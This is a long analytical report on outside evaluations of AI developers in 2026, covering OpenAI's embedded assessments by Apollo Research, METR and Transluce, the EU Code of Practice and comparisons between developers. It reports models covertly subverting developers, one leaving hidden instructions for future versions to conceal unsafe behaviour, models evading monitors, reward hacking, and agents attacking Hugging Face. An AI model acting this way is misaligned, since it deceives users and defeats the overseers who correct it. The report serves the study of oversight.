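Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. OpenAI had seen something similar while training GPT-5.6 Sol, which, according to UA.News, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

The blogger thezvi, whose full name is Zvi Mowshowitz, sets out the plan. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo will test four claims:

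- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

To check the claim about training, Apollo can compare what the model did in a training run with the reward it received. Someone who tests only the finished model may find that it deceives people, but not whether training rewarded the deception. OpenAI is also providing records of its interventions in training and of behaviour its monitors flagged.

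Finding no subversion in tests and internal records is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught it, so the claim about detectability is important. OpenAI itself had reported that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. A developer that wanted only praise would probably have left detectability off the list of questions. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and will state in both which questions it could not assess.

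METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample relevant checkpoints and read monitoring records and *rollouts* (recordings of the model's attempts at tasks). METR sets its own priorities within those limits and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more.

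This freedom matters because the monitoring records mostly point to behaviour that OpenAI has already caught. Suppose the monitors missed something serious in one in every 10,000 rollouts. If METR read 5,000 rollouts at random, it would have only about a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. It would do much better if it could follow up a suspicious pattern with a narrower search, or try to provoke the same behaviour in a checkpoint.

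OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring again. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement, which Mother Jones quotes, that the alignment work will be "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators running such experiments would ideally have the same access to the codebase and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

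Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by cheating. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning traces. They can also read selected tests, safety-case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and run some tests of their own.

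OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in early December, shows why test results are worth checking against real use. The company runs fixed tests for known failures, such as getting around restrictions or misleading users about an obstacle. It found that models that reason a lot about the tests they are taking respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that models behave better in tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so OpenAI concluded that the scores were useful for comparing models.

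Transluce can use the raw traces to examine the models' reasoning about what the tests were meant to measure. It may not be able to compare this with real use, because the materials it lists do not include records of real use.

Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The new assessments substantially expand OpenAI's earlier practice. A year before, its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. The new assessments cover how OpenAI trains its models, tests them and monitors them in internal use. Apollo's team alone will spend 24 person-months on its work, while the three Hugging Face investigators could spend at most 18 person-days on site.

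### Whom evaluators can talk to

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot starts, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is an ordinary precaution for a company with secrets to protect, but OpenAI could also keep out critics by interpreting "conflicts of interest" broadly.

OpenAI also controls which of its employees Apollo can interview. Apollo can suggest people, but OpenAI must approve them before any substantive conversation. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. An employee therefore cannot safely use Apollo to report something without a manager's knowledge.

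Suppose 5 of 100 employees know the company skipped a safety test, and an evaluator has time to interview 20. If the evaluator picks the 20 at random, there is about a 68 per cent chance at least one knows. Letting the company pick them can reduce that chance to zero, even if the company acts in good faith, because managers naturally suggest the people who can best explain a project, and those people may be the least likely to have doubts about it.

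Apollo also cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for this rule, since employees can be wrong about what their company does. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report, its questions exposed internal misunderstandings about training. An attested statement is also more useful than an anonymous remark because the company is accountable for it.

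But a company can more easily attest to a fact about its software than to an employee's complaint that managers rushed a test. Asking the company to attest to the complaint might also reveal who made it. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might not know what it was.

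### What they can publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can see it early and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

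Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that a released model deceived its testers in 2 per cent of runs and an internal one did so in 20 per cent, the public report could include only the lower figure. The restriction may hide the most important result.

The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce does not say in its post who decides if a dispute remains unresolved.

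Such a warning has some legal force. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions when they let the company reorganise. One requires the new corporation's directors to consider only its mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. Directors who received an unredacted warning would find it hard to claim later that they had not known. However, the public cannot see what the committee receives or whether anyone acts on it.

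Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. As a further protection against undisclosed restrictions, Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions, and how these affected its conclusions. It will also document the conditions of its assessment under AEF-1, a published standard for outside evaluations. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

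This right to report refusals may matter more than a longer list of permissions. A developer can still restrict access without formally refusing a request, but it will find outright refusals more embarrassing if it knows readers will hear about them.

### The terms beside METR's at Anthropic

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | OpenAI's alignment tests after training |
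| Duration | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Tools | Roughly those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Relevant code and data, reinforcement learning records, checkpoints | A handful of models with raw traces, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with alignment colleagues | Only employees OpenAI has approved | Only researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones |
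| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof | Editorial control, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories; METR can publicly disagree | Confidential information, but not for being unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | Non-public information; Transluce can say if it affected conclusions |

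METR's work at OpenAI is harder to compare because OpenAI described it as something the two organisations "intend" to do, within limits on access and resources that they would agree on.

The assessments differ most in scope and staff contact. Anthropic's six evaluators can follow a problem from one part of the company to another, but if Apollo's team found a broken security rule unrelated to subversion, it would have no clear right to investigate. The assessments differ less in redaction, since both companies can remove evidence and both groups of evaluators can tell readers that the removal mattered.

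Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can choose their words when they describe past events in an interview, but old messages can show what they knew and worried about at the time. Messages also contain private and irrelevant material, so a company could reasonably limit how evaluators use them, but that would not justify withholding them all.

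Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. He argued that embedded auditing fails if the company hires auditors for a specific job instead of giving them an employee's access. He may resent OpenAI for dismissing him, but he knows firsthand what outside investigators there needed.

Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what evaluators examine, or set different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its criticism should be read with some caution. Different terms are also reasonable when evaluators are studying different things. The complaint about OpenAI's control is stronger, although it also applies partly to Anthropic, which chose its evaluators and has three tiers of access.

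Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen good partners, but he too said the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce says its own pilot is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access."

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This may well be true for the questions each assessor is studying. But the lack of standards does not explain why OpenAI granted less access than Anthropic, which had no standard to follow either.

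### Why the same pledge led to different access

The obvious explanation is that OpenAI was less willing than Anthropic to let outsiders find and report embarrassing things. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord doesn't specify how deep evaluations must go, so OpenAI could meet it with much narrower terms. But Anthropic had reportedly sought strict editorial control too, so the two companies' positions might have looked much the same a few weeks earlier.

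Legal risk could also explain some of the difference. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI the week of the announcement. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. An evaluator's report, or an employee's remark to an evaluator, might become evidence in such a case. A company worried about this would want to approve interviewees and attest to their statements. But Altman made his promise two months before the lawsuit, and a court can order a company to hand over internal records whether or not evaluators have seen them.

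The signalling model shows how much this explanation could matter. Suppose narrow access has a shared cost of 30, and the chance of a damaging report is 0.10 for a developer committed to safety and 0.25 for an uncommitted one. As before, employee-level access has a shared cost of 40, and the chances are 0.15 and 0.60. A damaging report normally costs 120 after disputed redactions, as in the example for Anthropic, but it might cost a developer facing a major lawsuit 480.

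| Total expected cost | Loss of 120 | Loss of 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access, committed | 42 | 78 |
| Narrow access, uncommitted | 60 | 150 |
| Employee-level access, committed | 58 | 112 |
| Employee-level access, uncommitted | 112 | 328 |

If a reputation for commitment is worth 100, a developer without the lawsuit would grant narrow access whether or not it was committed to safety, so outsiders would learn nothing about its commitment from that access. With the lawsuit, even a committed developer would refuse employee-level access, and only a committed one would grant narrow access. OpenAI's terms could be as good a sign of commitment as Anthropic's if its legal exposure were that much greater, but outsiders do not know whether it is. OpenAI's power to redact evidence and withhold attestations also reduces the harm a report could do, which makes the higher loss less plausible.

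Security explains some of the restrictions better than others. OpenAI is admitting four organisations at once, and each brings more people who could leak information or be hacked. If each organisation had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8 per cent. METR also has staff inside Anthropic, so OpenAI might worry about its secrets reaching a rival. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address these risks directly. Limits on interviews do much less to protect the model weights. OpenAI could also have given one organisation deeper access instead of giving four less.

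The ban on publishing results about internal-only models probably protects commercial plans, since rivals could learn from those results what OpenAI is about to release. But METR's November report on Anthropic also drew on unreleased models, and METR could still publish its main estimate. OpenAI could have let Transluce publish something similar, such as whether an internal model behaved better or worse than the public ones, without describing the model's abilities.

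OpenAI says this is a first phase. According to Transluce, the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Anthropic also reached its present terms gradually, over several reviews by METR. But OpenAI already had experience to build on, having worked with METR's staff since GPT-4 and let them into its offices that summer. Altman also did not present employee-like access as a distant goal when he matched Anthropic's pledge.

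Together, the terms are mild evidence that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was less willing than Anthropic to risk exposure. They are stronger evidence that outsiders should not have given OpenAI much credit for the pledge before seeing a contract. The assessments still have some value, because Apollo and METR are looking for the kinds of misbehaviour that could embarrass OpenAI most, and OpenAI voluntarily let them look in such detail.

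OpenAI has also become more open in ways that do not depend on evaluators. In late November it published figures on how the *perplexity* of its base models, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* on 4 December that OpenAI had suggested perplexity as a measure of progress that could help companies pace AI development. Anthropic had redacted much of METR's evidence on the same subject, so although it gave embedded evaluators deeper access, it was not more open than OpenAI in every respect.

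By then, none of the assessors had published results from the November agreements, and Transluce's six weeks will run into January. The fuller assessment planned for early 2027 will test the claim that the first phase was only a beginning. OpenAI may need new secure systems before it can let outsiders see more of its models, but it could immediately let them choose whom to interview.

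## Access as a duty under the European Code of Practice

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the terms on which they gave evaluators access. Developers that offer their most advanced models in the European Union have less freedom, because the EU's AI Act obliges them to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that accept its Safety and Security chapter must let independent outsiders test their models, a requirement that was kept despite talk of removing it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

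### What signatories must provide

A developer that has signed the code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market, and outside evaluators must do part of the testing. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows two exemptions from outside testing. The first applies to a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, which requires it to score at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks. A new flagship model would seldom qualify. The second applies if the developer searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

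Evaluators must receive "adequate" access, information, time and other resources.

| Resource | What the chapter lists |
|---|---|
| Access | As appropriate: activations, gradients, raw output scores, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | As appropriate: the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; for example, at least 20 business days for most |
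| Other resources | Adequate computing, staff and engineering support |

A developer can dispute nearly every line because so much depends on the word "appropriate". The glossary defines this as suitable and necessary for the purpose, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes". The 20 business days are also only an example, although Charnock and colleagues describe them as a requirement.

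The terms are firmer after release, when signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The chapter sets no such limit on delays for testing done before release, so evaluators' right to publish is clearest after the model is on the market.

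Signatories must also tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, what access they gave their own testers and outside evaluators. The AI Office can therefore see whether outsiders lacked tools that the company's own staff used, as Apollo Research complained. The public gets at most a summary, which need not mention access.

Models that a company uses only internally may get no outside evaluation, because these rules don't apply to the lighter checks that signatories run during development. METR's spring exercise with four developers covered models of this kind.

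### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the French law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list in August 2026. The safety chapter has little relevance to most of the 21 companies. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers worldwide would have to meet the obligations it covers.

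Signing the Code is weak evidence of a commitment to safety. The AI Act applies to Meta's models in Europe whether or not Meta signs, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. UGGC Avocats adds that companies that don't sign can expect stricter checks. A developer that cared only about its legal costs might well sign. Meta's refusal is also hard to interpret, because it covered the chapters on copyright and transparency too. xAI's choice suggests that outside evaluation was not its main objection to the Code.

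### How much access is "appropriate"

Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to the three standards in the glossary.

| Level | Standard | Their reason | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: prompts, traces and helpful-only versions | Best practice | Developers already give pre-release access, and the Code requires traces and less protected versions after release | Minor updates and low-risk models |
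| AL2: adds fine-tuning and output probabilities | State of the art | Developers have offered these tools before | Large gains in capability |
| AL3: adds activations and gradients | More innovative | No outsider had piloted this on a closed model | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

This is their reading and not the Commission's. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, and that a developer using "best practice" or even "state of the art" methods does not necessarily comply. They also relied on public information, so they may have misjudged the access developers provide.

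They treat AL1 as the minimum, but the text supports a higher minimum for the most capable models. According to its first recital, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art. Outside evaluators must also meet the same standards of method as internal teams, which include drawing out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers would. If an attacker could fine-tune the model, an evaluator limited to prompts would struggle to meet that standard. A developer could reply that the chapter mentions fine-tuning only as an example and tells signatories to weigh the security risks of deeper access.

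The standards also change as the industry does. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of these models accept as best, so the companies bound by the rule help decide how demanding it is. If they all agreed that a week with an API was enough, that standard would be low. "State of the art" means the forefront of research and technology, which a single developer can advance. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By October 2026, METR had six people working at Anthropic. Anthropic may have raised what the Code requires of its rivals, but only if the AI Office agrees that such access is now the state of the art.

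### Since enforcement began

The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91, 92 and 101 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can argue over how much access is adequate for an evaluator it has engaged, but it has much less control over access when the Commission evaluates the model.

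The AI Office has so far done more publicly to settle who should evaluate models than what evaluators should be able to see. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission published its account of the meeting, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on 21 October.

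The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders have "employee-like access" over an extended period. The AI Office asks what such evaluators should see, how long they should stay, what they may publish, and when a developer may redact or delay their findings. Anthropic and METR had already settled most of these questions by contract. The workshop will not be binding, but if the AI Office concluded that embedding was the state of the art for some risks, a developer would find it harder to defend offering evaluators only API access.

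Little public evidence shows what access signatories have provided because of the Code. Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but that was the company's own account. Two months after the Code appeared, the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had far less than 20 business days. That does not prove a breach, because the 20-day figure is only an example and an exemption might have applied to some risks.

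The Code has also become a standard for assessing companies that never signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared outside testing at eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with the chapter's rules on evaluators.

### Other minimum standards

Under AEF-1, the standard that Transluce is using at OpenAI, the access an evaluator needs depends on the question being studied. According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends sharing system prompts, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, and letting evaluators fine-tune the model if its users can. This approach is more useful than a fixed list of access requirements, since different questions need different tools. But a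 developer and an evaluator can disagree about what is sufficient, and no law requires either to adopt the standard.

The White House Accord of September 2026 leaves the depth of access entirely to developers, which is why OpenAI could present its narrow assessments as a way of carrying out the Accord. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, does not set a required depth either. Large developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved with each new frontier model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. That statement would be public, whereas under the European rules the fuller description of access goes only to the AI Office.

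### What a minimum does to the signal

If the law requires a certain depth of access, outsiders learn nothing about a developer's commitment when it grants that access. They may still learn something if it goes further. In the earlier signalling example, access to reasoning traces cost a committed developer 30 and an uncommitted one 70, while employee-level access cost them 70 and 160. If the law makes both grant access to traces, they incur the first cost regardless, and going on to employee-level access costs the committed developer another 40 and the uncommitted one another 90.

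The next table shows the deepest access each developer would grant if outsiders treated that access as proof of commitment to safety. It gives results for two assumptions about how much a reputation for commitment is worth.

| | Reputation worth 50 | Reputation worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No legal minimum | Committed: traces. Uncommitted: API only | Committed: employee-level. Uncommitted: traces at most |
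| Traces required | Committed: employee-level. Uncommitted: traces | Both: employee-level |

With a reputation worth 50, the requirement means the committed developer can no longer distinguish itself by showing traces, so it gives evaluators employee-level access, and the uncommitted developer does not follow. With a reputation worth 100, the requirement removes the signal at employee level too, because the uncommitted developer has to add so little access to match it. Outsiders then lose a way to tell the two apart, although evaluators see more of the uncommitted developer, which has more to hide.

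A requirement could also make the reputation less valuable. If customers came to regard compliance with the European Code as good enough, the extra credit for employee-level access might fall from 50 to 30, and neither developer would then do more than the law required.

Vague wording makes a minimum requirement cheaper to meet. Suppose a developer can plausibly claim that API access is adequate, but the AI Office might later disagree and impose a fine equivalent to 500. Leaving reputation aside, API access costs a developer committed to safety 6 and an uncommitted one 12.

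- If the chance of a fine is 2 per cent, API access costs them 16 and 22 in total. Both choose it over traces and claim to comply.
- At 8 per cent, the totals are 46 and 52. The committed developer grants traces, which cost it only 30, but the uncommitted one still prefers the API.
- At 12 per cent, the totals are 66 and 72, so both grant traces.

A vague minimum for access, enforced only occasionally, can therefore preserve some evidence of developers' commitment to safety that a clear minimum would remove. It does this by letting the developer with the most to hide be examined the least, and outsiders can use the evidence only if they know what access each developer granted.

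### Why a minimum may be worth the lost signal

A supporter of mandatory access would say that the main purpose of evaluation is to find dangerous models, and that learning how committed developers are to safety is a by-product. Suppose five uncommitted developers each give evaluators only API access, with a 5 per cent chance of a damaging finding at each. The chance of at least one such finding is about 23 per cent. If the law makes all five provide reasoning traces, and this raises the chance at each to 30 per cent, the chance of at least one finding rises to about 83 per cent. Knowing which developers are uncommitted may help customers avoid them, but it does little for people harmed by a model that others chose to use.

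Tlaie and Farrell also argue that early decisions about auditing will shape the industry's habits, and that weak practices will be harder to change once companies are used to them. They note that Europe already requires thorough audits of very large online platforms, with access to source code, and outside assessment of high-risk medical devices. CSET treats the chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that may influence expectations outside Europe. Tlaie also helped write the paper that matches the access levels to the Code, so the two papers' support for deeper access is not entirely independent.

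On balance the case for a minimum is stronger, because the lost signal was never very reliable and the extra testing can catch problems directly. But this case assumes that somebody checks whether developers meet the minimum. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the people who led the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to review the chapter regularly, such as every two years. If the AI Office lacked the staff to question what developers call adequate, the result would be the 2 per cent case, in which every developer grants API access.

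The Commission could recover much of the lost information with little extra work. Signatories already have to describe to the AI Office the access they gave evaluators. If they also had to publish that description, with security details removed, outsiders could see which developers had given more than the minimum access.

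## How the developers compare, and whether deeper access goes with better conduct

Until regulators publish what access each developer grants, outsiders have to piece it together from model documentation, evaluators' reports and companies' survey answers. The most complete single collection is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. The table combines it with later agreements. "Not documented" means there is no known public record, not that the developer refused. The entries for Mistral and the Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) are as of June.

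| Developer | Deepest documented access | Evaluator and date | Publication rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, roughly as its own risk assessors have | METR, from October 2026 | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
| OpenAI | Checkpoints, training records, available traces and relevant code | Apollo Research, agreement of November 2026 | Two reports, without confidential information |
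| OpenAI | Internal signals from models during training | Goodfire, agreement of November 2026 | Some findings; full terms not documented |
| Google | Most capable internal model with raw traces, and non-public information | METR, February to March 2026 | No approval needed for METR's joint report; Google could withhold its own information or leave silently |
| Meta | As for Google | As for Google | As for Google |
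| xAI | Model access, depth not documented | METR, date not documented | Not documented |
| Mistral | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Z.ai | None before it released GLM-5, according to the company | None | None |

Z.ai looks worse than the companies near it in the table mainly because it replied to the Institute's survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral said the index did not suit its approach to developing models.

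xAI is the most puzzling case. It signed the safety chapter of the European Code and, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the White House Accord, so it has twice endorsed outside evaluation. But its documentation for Grok 4.1 does not specify any outside testing before release. The company pays outsiders who report security bugs, but it excludes the behaviour of its models from that scheme.

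### Routine testing before release

Embedded teams are new, and only two developers have them. The Future of Life Institute also recorded the ordinary outside testing of one flagship model from each company, and the comparison between companies looks different there.

| Developer and model | Named outside testers | Deepest access reported | Longest test | Publishing pre-release results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
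| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, AISI | Helpful-only model, with traces for those who need them | Two to three weeks | Needs OpenAI's approval |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI, Handshake AI; four others on biological risks | Helpful-only model | Not documented | Not documented |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters off | Two to three weeks | Google writes a summary and has the final say |
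| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Pre-release checkpoints with traces | Not documented | Allowed after Anthropic's review and possible redaction |

A developer can be ahead of others on one aspect of access and behind on another. Anthropic has granted the deepest access of any developer, but it had the fewest named testers for this model, and one of the index's reviewers described its "minimal external footprint". OpenAI had a broader group of outside testers, but they finished only after its staff were already using the model widely. Meta said its testers finished before its staff were using the model widely, which is the better order if the concern is what a model might do inside the company.

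The four leading developers all let outsiders test models before release with some safeguards off, and in the spring all four showed METR raw traces. OpenAI and Meta reported letting outsiders use a helpful-only model, and Anthropic had done so for government testers, but Google reported only switching off filters. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have announced embedded evaluators, and only OpenAI has announced that an outside firm will study a closed model's internals. No developer is known to have given evaluators the weights of a closed flagship model, or a right to stay that the developer could not revoke.

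The common kinds of access are also poorly suited to detecting some of the dangers that appeared in 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has a commercial interest in wider access, but its point about timing still holds.

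### Access beside independent grades

If deep access is a sign of commitment, the developers that grant it should also behave better in other ways. For the index, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table shows their grades beside two sets of benchmark results that they had available when grading. Stanford's HELM Safety tests, among other things, whether models resist jailbreaks and whether they discriminate. The dashboard of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) includes tests of whether models lie under pressure and whether they refuse dangerous questions about viruses.

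| Developer | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | HELM Safety (higher is better) | CAIS dashboard (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 0.96 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | 0.97 | 42.3 |
| Google | 2.01 | C+ | C | 0.87 | 57.7 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Not available | Not available |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | 0.81 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | 0.98 | 56.3 |
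| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | 0.87 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 0.80 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.67 | 69.3 |

The four developers that took part in METR's spring exercise have the four highest overall scores. If scores were unrelated to participation, the chance of this would be 1 in 126, so it is probably not luck.

But part of this match comes from how the index is built. The risk assessment grade counts outside testing directly, and ten of the 37 indicators concern how much a company discloses. A secretive developer therefore scores badly and also has little documented access, even if its conduct is no worse than its rivals'. The grades for current harms depend less on disclosure, because they draw on benchmarks and known incidents. On a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, the four participants average about 1.9 points more than the other five for risk assessment, but only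 about 1.0 more for current harms. Meta, which gave METR the same access as Google did, scores below Z.ai and Alibaba on current harms.

The benchmarks fit the pattern even less well. Alibaba has no documented outside testing, yet its model had the best HELM Safety score of the eight tested. Google's model did worse on the CAIS dashboard than the models from xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Results from a newer tracker fit the pattern better. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on 2 December that leading models differed greatly in how safely they behaved as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models did worst. DeepSeek and Mistral publish open-weight models and have no documented outside testing before release. But anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so its developer may have less reason to perfect them, regardless of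 its attitude to outside evaluators.

### Costly promises

A promise to stop developing a dangerous model tests a company's commitment more than a benchmark does, because the company could lose its place in the market by keeping it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. It now says it would consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pause pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it.

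All four developers that gave METR their internal models and traces have since weakened their most demanding promise. This does not make them worse than the rest, because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published no safety framework and so had no such pledge to weaken. Counting broken promises would make companies look better for never having made any.

Anthropic gave METR employee-level access eight months after dropping its pledge to pause. The two decisions are compatible, because a company could honestly be willing to bear the cost of access but not the much larger cost of a pause. In the earlier signalling example, employee-level access cost a committed developer 70, and stopping work while rivals carried on might cost many times as much. Access may also have partly replaced the pledge, since a company that no longer promises to stop has more need of outsiders who can vouch for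 it.

Some developers have made sacrifices. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its model. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. In September it paused more, then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mark Zuckerberg also said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

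These acts do not correspond to depth of access. OpenAI gave evaluators less freedom than Anthropic did, yet it cancelled the release of a flagship model, and Meta delayed one without having any embedded evaluators. OpenAI also had more to react to, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A model that exceeds its authority is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the developers gave up by delaying, since they do not know whether the models were otherwise ready for release.

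How companies treat people who speak to outsiders may be more revealing, because evaluators depend on those people. OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety employees in October for violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (CNBC, 2026). Two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders cannot determine who is right. Reviewers for the index marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, although the company had been fairly open with METR.

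Nine companies are too few for any statistical conclusion about commitment. Among the four leaders, Anthropic grants the deepest access and has the highest score, and OpenAI comes second on both, but random scores would rank those two first and second one time in twelve. Comparing all nine does not help much, because the four leaders also share a home country, large budgets and established safety teams. The record supports the claim that developers which grant deep access tend to be more open and to have more developed safety programmes, but gives little support to the stronger claim that they more often keep promises that require sacrifice.

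### Other reasons for granting access

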